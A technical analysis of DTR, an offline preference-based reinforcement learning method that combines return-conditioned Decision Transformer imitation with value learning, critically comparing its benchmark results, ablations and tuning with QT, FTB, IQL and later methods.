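An overrated step raises the return-to-go only for that step and earlier ones in the same recording. In the six-state example, the label of 3 on the step from state 4 to state 5 raises the total for 2-4-5 but not for 1-4-6. A policy that starts in state 1 and aims for a high return therefore follows 1-3-5. Value learning instead passes the 3 back to every recording that enters state 4.

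TD3+BC's imitation term constrains only single actions, so it does not favour 1→3 over 1→4 when both are recorded. Return-conditioned imitation also keeps to recorded actions, but it favours those from trajectories with high returns. Tu and colleagues gave a similar answer when reviewers asked how DTR differs from ordinary offline constraints.

Total reward labels can also be more reliable than single labels. Suppose two recordings differ in true reward by 0.1 per step, and each label has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two single labels has an error with a standard deviation of 1.4, which hides the gap. Over 1,000 steps, the gap in total reward grows to 100, while the standard deviation of the error grows only to 45.

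In *Flow to Better*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in locomotion after fitting a reward model to just 15 comparisons from a simulated judge. On five datasets, learned and true rewards had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 for single steps and 0.97 to 1.00 for whole recordings. Differences in recording length may explain part of this gap for Hopper and Walker2d. HalfCheetah's recordings run to the time limit, however, and its correlation on medium-replay data still rose from 0.68 for steps to 0.98 for recordings. The gap was smaller on five robot-arm tasks, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.80 for steps and 0.56 to 0.87 for recordings.

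Stronger evidence comes from Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QT, combines a Decision Transformer with value learning, and DTR builds on it. In one experiment they withheld all of a recording's true reward until its last step. The total stayed correct, but the division among steps was as wrong as it could be. These are average scores over six locomotion datasets:

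| Method | Reward at each step | All reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 69.9 | 7.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 61.7 | 50.8 |
| QT | 81.0 | 68.6 |

CQL almost stopped working, while the two return-conditioned methods lost 11 to 12 points. Misplaced credit is not the only cause of CQL's drop, because value learning also has to propagate a late reward back through hundreds of steps. The results still support the idea that return conditioning tolerates poor credit assignment as long as the total rewards are correct.

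Tying the policy to high-return trajectories offers no such protection when the totals are wrong. If the reward model overrates one gait by 0.1 at every step, the return of a 1,000-step recording of that gait is 100 too high, enough to erase the gap in the example above. Returns-to-go near the end of a recording sum only a few labels, so errors there have less chance to cancel out.

An arbitrary offset in the reward labels causes the same problem here as in value learning. If the labels are negative, a trajectory that ends early in a fall can have a higher return than a longer one.

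### How DTR trains the policy

DTR first fits three reward models to the comparisons, normalises and averages their labels, and computes a return-to-go for every recorded step. It then trains the policy on short windows of a recording, usually 20 steps long. A transformer reads the states, actions and returns-to-go in the window and predicts each action $\hat a_i$. Tu and colleagues also have it predict the states, to improve its internal representation.

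Two value networks learn from the same windows. For a step $i$ that lies $n$ steps before the window's last step $t$, the target is

$$\hat r_i+\gamma\,\hat r_{i+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{i+n-1}+\gamma^{n}\,\min\left\{Q_1(s_t,\hat a_t),\;Q_2(s_t,\hat a_t)\right\}.$$

The target adds up the reward labels along the recorded trajectory and uses an estimate only at the end of the window. In a 20-step window, the first step's target contains 19 labels and the estimate.

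Such *n-step* targets limit stitching on their own, because each one follows a single recording for several steps. In the six-state example, a window of the recording 1-4-6 that ends at state 4 can give the step 1→4 a target of 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. A window that runs to state 6 gives it 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. If both windows are equally common, the network learns the average, 3.75, so going to state 3 looks better, with a value of 4. The same averaging would undervalue a good join between recordings.

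The policy minimises an imitation loss minus a weighted value term:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\sum_i\left(\|\hat a_i-a_i\|^2+\|\hat s_i-s_i\|^2\right)-\frac{\eta}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i),\qquad \eta=\eta_{\max}\times\frac{\text{training step}}{\text{total steps}}.$$

Dividing by the average size of $Q$ serves the same purpose as in TD3+BC. The weight $\eta$ starts at zero and grows linearly, an approach Tu and colleagues sum up as "Learn to walk before you can run." The policy therefore starts by imitating the data and puts more weight on maximizing $Q$ as training goes on.

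To see how the weight works, suppose the recorded torque is 0.2, the permitted range is −1 to 1, and each extra unit of torque raises the value by 10% of the value's average size. The loss is then lowest at a torque of $0.2+0.05\eta$. This is 0.2 at the start of training, when $\eta$ is 0, then 0.25 when $\eta$ reaches 1 and 0.3 when it reaches 2. Once $\eta$ reaches 16, the policy uses the maximum torque.

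The two extremes of $\eta_{\max}$ correspond to existing methods. With $\eta_{\max}=0$, the value term disappears and the policy is a Decision Transformer trained on learned rewards. As $\eta_{\max}$ grows without limit, the imitation term becomes negligible and the method becomes TD3 with learned rewards, where nothing keeps the policy from choosing unfamiliar actions whose values are overestimated.

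### Choosing among five target returns

A poor choice of target return can badly hurt a Decision Transformer's performance, so DTR tries five targets in parallel: 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the highest labelled return in the dataset. It produces a candidate action for each target, and the robot takes the one with the highest estimated value.

Tu and colleagues lower the target by a fixed amount after each step, so that it reaches zero at the end of the episode. A target of 3,000 over 1,000 steps falls by 3 per step, even if the robot has just stumbled and earned nothing. The robot receives no true reward to subtract, and they chose not to subtract the reward model's predictions because the model generalises poorly to unfamiliar states and needs extra computation.

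Selecting by value can bring back the false stitching that return conditioning avoids. The highest labelled total in the six-state example is 5, so the lowest target is 2.5. From state 1, that target is closest to the recording labelled 3, which goes to state 4, while the higher targets lead to state 3. Selection by value picks the bad step to state 4 if the value network has learned 4.5 for that state, but the good step to state 3 if it has learned the averaged 3.75. The protection from return conditioning therefore depends partly on the accuracy of the value estimates whose errors it is meant to guard against.

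The choice probably matters less when the value term has already shaped the policy. On Walker2d's medium-replay data with true rewards, Hu and colleagues found that selecting by value raised a plain Decision Transformer's score from 79.4 to 87.6, but QT's only from 97.7 to 98.5.

### Results on locomotion and hand tasks

Tu and colleagues trained DTR on the nine locomotion datasets with crowd workers' preferences, using five random seeds. They also adapted the Decision Transformer and QT to learned rewards, and call the second of these Pb-QT ("Pb" for preference-based). The table averages the three datasets for each body. The scores for FTB, the method in *Flow to Better*, and for most of the other rivals come from earlier papers:

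| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | All nine | Origin of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 49.3 | 57.1 | 49.2 | 51.86 | copied |
| DPPO | 62.6 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 64.91 | partly copied |
| Decision Transformer | 76.8 | 76.0 | 49.6 | 67.49 | own runs |
| Shin and colleagues' method | 84.5 | 71.3 | 59.2 | 71.68 | copied |
| IQL | 85.0 | 77.4 | 57.4 | 73.29 | copied |
| FTB | 89.6 | 87.6 | 55.1 | 77.42 | copied |
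| Pb-QT | 89.6 | 91.7 | 53.6 | 78.32 | own runs |
| DTR | 92.4 | 97.6 | 58.7 | 82.88 | own runs |

DTR has the highest average score, 82.88, measured at the final checkpoint of each run. Tu and colleagues also report 85.10 for the best checkpoint, but finding that checkpoint requires true rewards. DTR's scores also vary less between seeds than Pb-QT's, with an average standard deviation of 1.2 points compared with 4.4.

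Other methods outscore DTR on all three HalfCheetah datasets. Shin and colleagues' method scores 47.5 to DTR's 43.6 on medium and 42.3 to DTR's 40.6 on medium-replay, and DPPO scores slightly higher than DTR on medium-expert.

On Adroit's hand tasks, Tu and colleagues compared four methods:

| Dataset | IQL | Decision Transformer | Pb-QT | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 99.8 | 115.3 | 111.2 | 114.0 |
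| Pen, cloned | 93.7 | 104.6 | 69.1 | 86.6 |
| Door, human | 9.7 | 14.2 | 26.0 | 33.3 |
| Door, cloned | 2.2 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Hammer, human | 11.8 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Hammer, cloned | 11.4 | 4.0 | 14.6 | 26.7 |
| Average | 38.10 | 41.29 | 41.10 | 49.11 |

DTR scores highest on the door and hammer tasks, though still far below the expert score of 100. On the cloned pen data, it scores 18 points below the plain Decision Transformer and 7 below IQL, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points.

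Tu and colleagues explain the Pen results the same way as the HalfCheetah results, by a mismatched benchmark reward and weak stitching. The stitching explanation does not fit Pen, because the Decision Transformer, which stitches worst of the four methods, has the best score. A mismatched benchmark reward would presumably affect all four methods, since they learn from the same kind of preferences.

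A better explanation for Pen may be that the labels misled the value term. Hu and colleagues report that, with true rewards, the Decision Transformer scored 79.5 and 75.8 on the two pen datasets and QT scored 129.6 and 125.0, so value learning added about 50 points on each. With learned rewards, value learning lowered the score by 4 points on the human data and 36 on the cloned data. Such a drop would be expected from Tu and colleagues' argument if the labels were badly biased, although they do not make this comparison. The two papers' set-ups clearly differ, since the Decision Transformer scored higher with learned rewards in one than with true rewards in the other.

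### Safeguard or stronger learner?

With learned reward labels, a plain Decision Transformer scored lower than IQL on eight of the nine locomotion datasets and 5.8 points lower on average. Its inability to stitch together parts of different trajectories hurt its performance more than any resulting protection from reward bias helped.

The combined methods beat IQL with learned rewards, but QT also beats IQL with true rewards. On these nine datasets with true rewards, Hu and colleagues report an average of 89.8 for QT, about 8 points above the 81.6 that Yuan and colleagues report for IQL. With learned rewards, Pb-QT leads IQL by 5 points and DTR leads it by 9.6. Much of DTR's lead could come from a stronger offline algorithm rather than from better handling of wrong labels. This estimate is rough because it compares runs from different papers.

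An ablation by Hu and colleagues also supports this. On Walker2d's medium-replay data with true rewards, they replaced return-conditioned imitation with plain imitation but kept the value term, and the score fell from 98.5 to 82.2. Return conditioning evidently helped even when the labels were correct, though the swap may also have changed the policy's network.

Tu and colleagues have some evidence that DTR is robust. They plot its average with learned rewards beside the base method's average with true rewards and describe the two as comparable. They do not give the base method's average as a number, so it is unclear how it relates to Hu and colleagues' 89.8.

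None of these scores measures reward bias directly. A policy can score well because it avoids overrated steps, because its labels were accurate, or because cautious policies do well on that dataset. Bai and colleagues reported how far STAR's value estimates exceed its true returns, but Tu and colleagues do not report this for DTR. They also did not add known errors to true rewards and compare how much each algorithm's performance drops, which would test their explanation more directly.

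### The closest rival already combines both

Some reviewers considered DTR a clever combination of existing techniques. Tu and colleagues reply that their main contribution is the finding that return-conditioned imitation counters the false stitching caused by reward bias. They also argue that DTR is easy to implement and a strong baseline.

QT already has the combined loss, the n-step target and the choice among several target returns. Pb-QT's scores match those of the base method in Tu and colleagues' ablations on every dataset. DTR's 4.6-point lead over Pb-QT therefore measures the effect of the growing weight and ensemble normalisation, not of return-conditioned imitation, which both methods use. The lead is well outside the variation between runs, with a standard error of about 1 point if the runs are independent. More than 90% of it comes from four datasets: Walker2d medium, Hopper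 medium, Hopper medium-replay and HalfCheetah medium-expert.

QT also shows that return-conditioned imitation does not prevent stitching, or joining pieces of different recordings, once the value term is strong. In the large Maze2D maze, which requires stitching, QT scored 240.1 with true rewards, compared with 2.3 for the Decision Transformer and 49.6 for CQL. The loss does not distinguish good joins from bad ones, so a weight on the value term that permits this much stitching would also permit bad joins if the labels were wrong.

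### What the growing weight adds

With ensemble normalisation, replacing the constant weight with a growing one raises the average from 79.63 to 82.88, a gain of 3.3 points with a standard error of about 0.5. Just over half of the gain comes from Walker2d's medium-replay data and another 30% from Hopper's medium-expert data. On Hopper's medium and medium-replay data, the growing weight slightly lowers the score. Without normalisation, the gain is less convincing, at 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.1.

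A gradual start makes sense because the value network's estimates are inaccurate at first, and a policy trained to maximize them can move away from the recorded trajectories. In Tu and colleagues' plot of the first 15,000 of the 50,000 training steps, the growing weight gives higher and steadier scores than a constant one.

But the schedule also changes the total amount of value learning in the policy. A weight that rises linearly from 0 to $\eta_{\max}$ over training averages $\eta_{\max}/2$. If the constant weight was set to $\eta_{\max}$, some of the gain may come from using less value learning. A run with a constant weight of $\eta_{\max}/2$ would separate the effect of raising the weight gradually from the effect of a lower average weight.

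### Training without the unlabelled recordings

Tu and colleagues also trained DTR only on the segments that people had compared, and its average fell from 82.9 to 73.4. They interpret this as support for their theorem, in which more unlabelled data reduces the error in the value estimates.

Half of the drop comes from Hopper's medium-replay data, where the score fell from 92.5 to 49.0. Scores hardly changed on Hopper's medium data or on any of the HalfCheetah datasets. The remaining data were not scarce, since 2,000 comparisons of two 200-step segments contain up to 800,000 distinct steps, or fewer if segments overlap. If the policy was trained directly on these segments, its returns-to-go also covered at most 200 steps instead of a whole episode. The experiment does not separate the effect of shorter recordings from the effect of having less data.

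Tu and colleagues also tested DTR with fewer comparisons and found that it still performed well, but they used only the three medium datasets, where even uninformative labels do little harm. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d would have been a harder test.

### FTB and the copied scores

Flow-to-Better (FTB) generates improved trajectories for a policy to imitate, instead of learning a value function. Zhang and colleagues sort the recorded trajectories by total learned reward into 20 groups. They then train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data by gradually removing the noise, to take a trajectory from one group and produce one from the next group up. On D4RL, FTB repeatedly improves the 300 best recorded trajectories, keeping a new version only if its total learned reward is more than 5% higher. The policy then imitates the best results.

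On Hopper's medium-replay data, this raised the average true return of the selected recordings from 1,441 to 3,079. The best return rose only from 3,189 to 3,295, so on this dataset FTB mostly brought weaker recordings close to the best. FTB also takes a lot of compute. It took Zhang and colleagues about 36 hours and 23 GB of graphics memory per locomotion task, while DTR took Tu and colleagues about 10 hours and 2.7 GB on an older graphics card. IQL took about 5 hours.

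DTR's lead over FTB is hard to interpret because the two methods learned from different human labels. Tu and colleagues used Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels for DTR, but copied the scores for FTB and for Shin and colleagues' method from *Flow to Better*, which used labels collected for the Preference Transformer. IQL with a standard reward model averages 63.7 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 73.3 in Yuan and colleagues'. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the two scores are 11.6 and 87.1. Changing the labels and code can thus shift a score by more than the 5.5 points that separate DTR from FTB.

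DTR's lead over FTB also comes mostly from datasets that are poor tests of reward models. On the four datasets where true rewards clearly helped IQL (medium-replay for Hopper and Walker2d, medium-expert for Hopper and HalfCheetah), DTR averages 93.7 and FTB 93.0. Hopper's medium dataset alone accounts for almost 60% of DTR's overall advantage, with DTR scoring 90.7 and FTB 61.9. Li and colleagues' ATAC scored 94.0 on that dataset with every reward set to zero.

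### Setting the weight without true rewards

The best value of $\eta_{\max}$ varies widely across datasets. Tu and colleagues use 3 for Hopper's medium-replay data, 2 for Walker2d, 0.1 for Pen and 0.001 for the cloned door data. They also shorten the window from 20 steps to 5 on two HalfCheetah datasets. They explain that a high weight risks overestimating unfamiliar actions, while a low one makes the policy too conservative to stitch trajectories together. On the medium-replay datasets, they chose the weight using training curves of the true score, which a team with only human comparisons would not have.

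For 12 of the 15 datasets, DTR's maximum weight equals the constant weight that Hu and colleagues used for QT with true rewards. On the other three, all from HalfCheetah, Tu and colleagues reduced it from 5 to 1 on two and from 2.5 to 0.1 on the third. The matching values suggest that they did little new tuning on most tasks, but those values still depended on true rewards.

The right weight also depends on how well the labels divide reward among steps. Hu and colleagues varied $\eta$ for QT on Walker2d's medium-replay data, first with true rewards at every step and then with the whole reward at the end:

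| Rewards | $\eta=0.01$ | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ | $\eta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 88.0 | 89.2 | 95.4 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| All at the end | 78.5 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

Of the five weights, 2 works best when the step rewards are right, but it ruins the policy when they are badly misplaced. A weight of 0.01 scores about 10 points lower in the first case and is by far the safest choice in the second. Learned labels presumably fall between these cases, but comparisons of whole segments are not enough to tell where. Without true rewards, a team would do better to start with a small weight and accept a lower score than to copy a large weight from a benchmark.

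### Later work that uses DTR

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, keep DTR's policy learning but replace its reward model. Their preferred version, C-DPR, trains a diffusion model to remove noise from single pairs of states and actions. The model does this twice for each pair, once as if the pair came from a preferred segment and once as if it came from a rejected one. If the squared errors are $e^+$ and $e^-$, the reward is approximately

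$$-\log(1-D),\qquad D=\frac{\exp(-e^+)}{\exp(-e^+)+\exp(-e^-)}.$$

Errors of 0.2 and 0.7 give a reward of 0.97, and swapping them gives 0.47. The full reward averages this value over different noise levels. Training still treats every step of a preferred segment as a good example, so a stumble in an otherwise fast run can again receive too much reward.

These are DTR's scores with its usual reward model and with C-DPR:

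| Dataset | DTR | DTR with C-DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 91.75 | 86.94 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 93.04 | 80.99 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 110.85 | 111.04 |
| Walker2d-medium | 79.01 | 87.37 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 79.00 | 86.67 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 109.58 | 112.22 |

The averages are almost the same, 93.9 and 94.2. C-DPR improves all three Walker2d scores and clearly lowers two of the three Hopper scores, so DTR is still sensitive to its reward model despite return conditioning. The left-hand column also suggests that DTR's results are reproducible. Tu and colleagues report an average of 95.0 for these six datasets, and the only large difference is on Walker2d-medium, where they report 86.6.

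STAR is the other successor with direct comparisons. Bai and colleagues' maze results for STAR also cover DTR, which Tu and colleagues did not test on AntMaze, although Yuan and colleagues' platform supports that benchmark. On AntMaze, DTR with learned labels came within 3 points of IQL with true rewards, so it can still stitch trajectories together when a task requires it.
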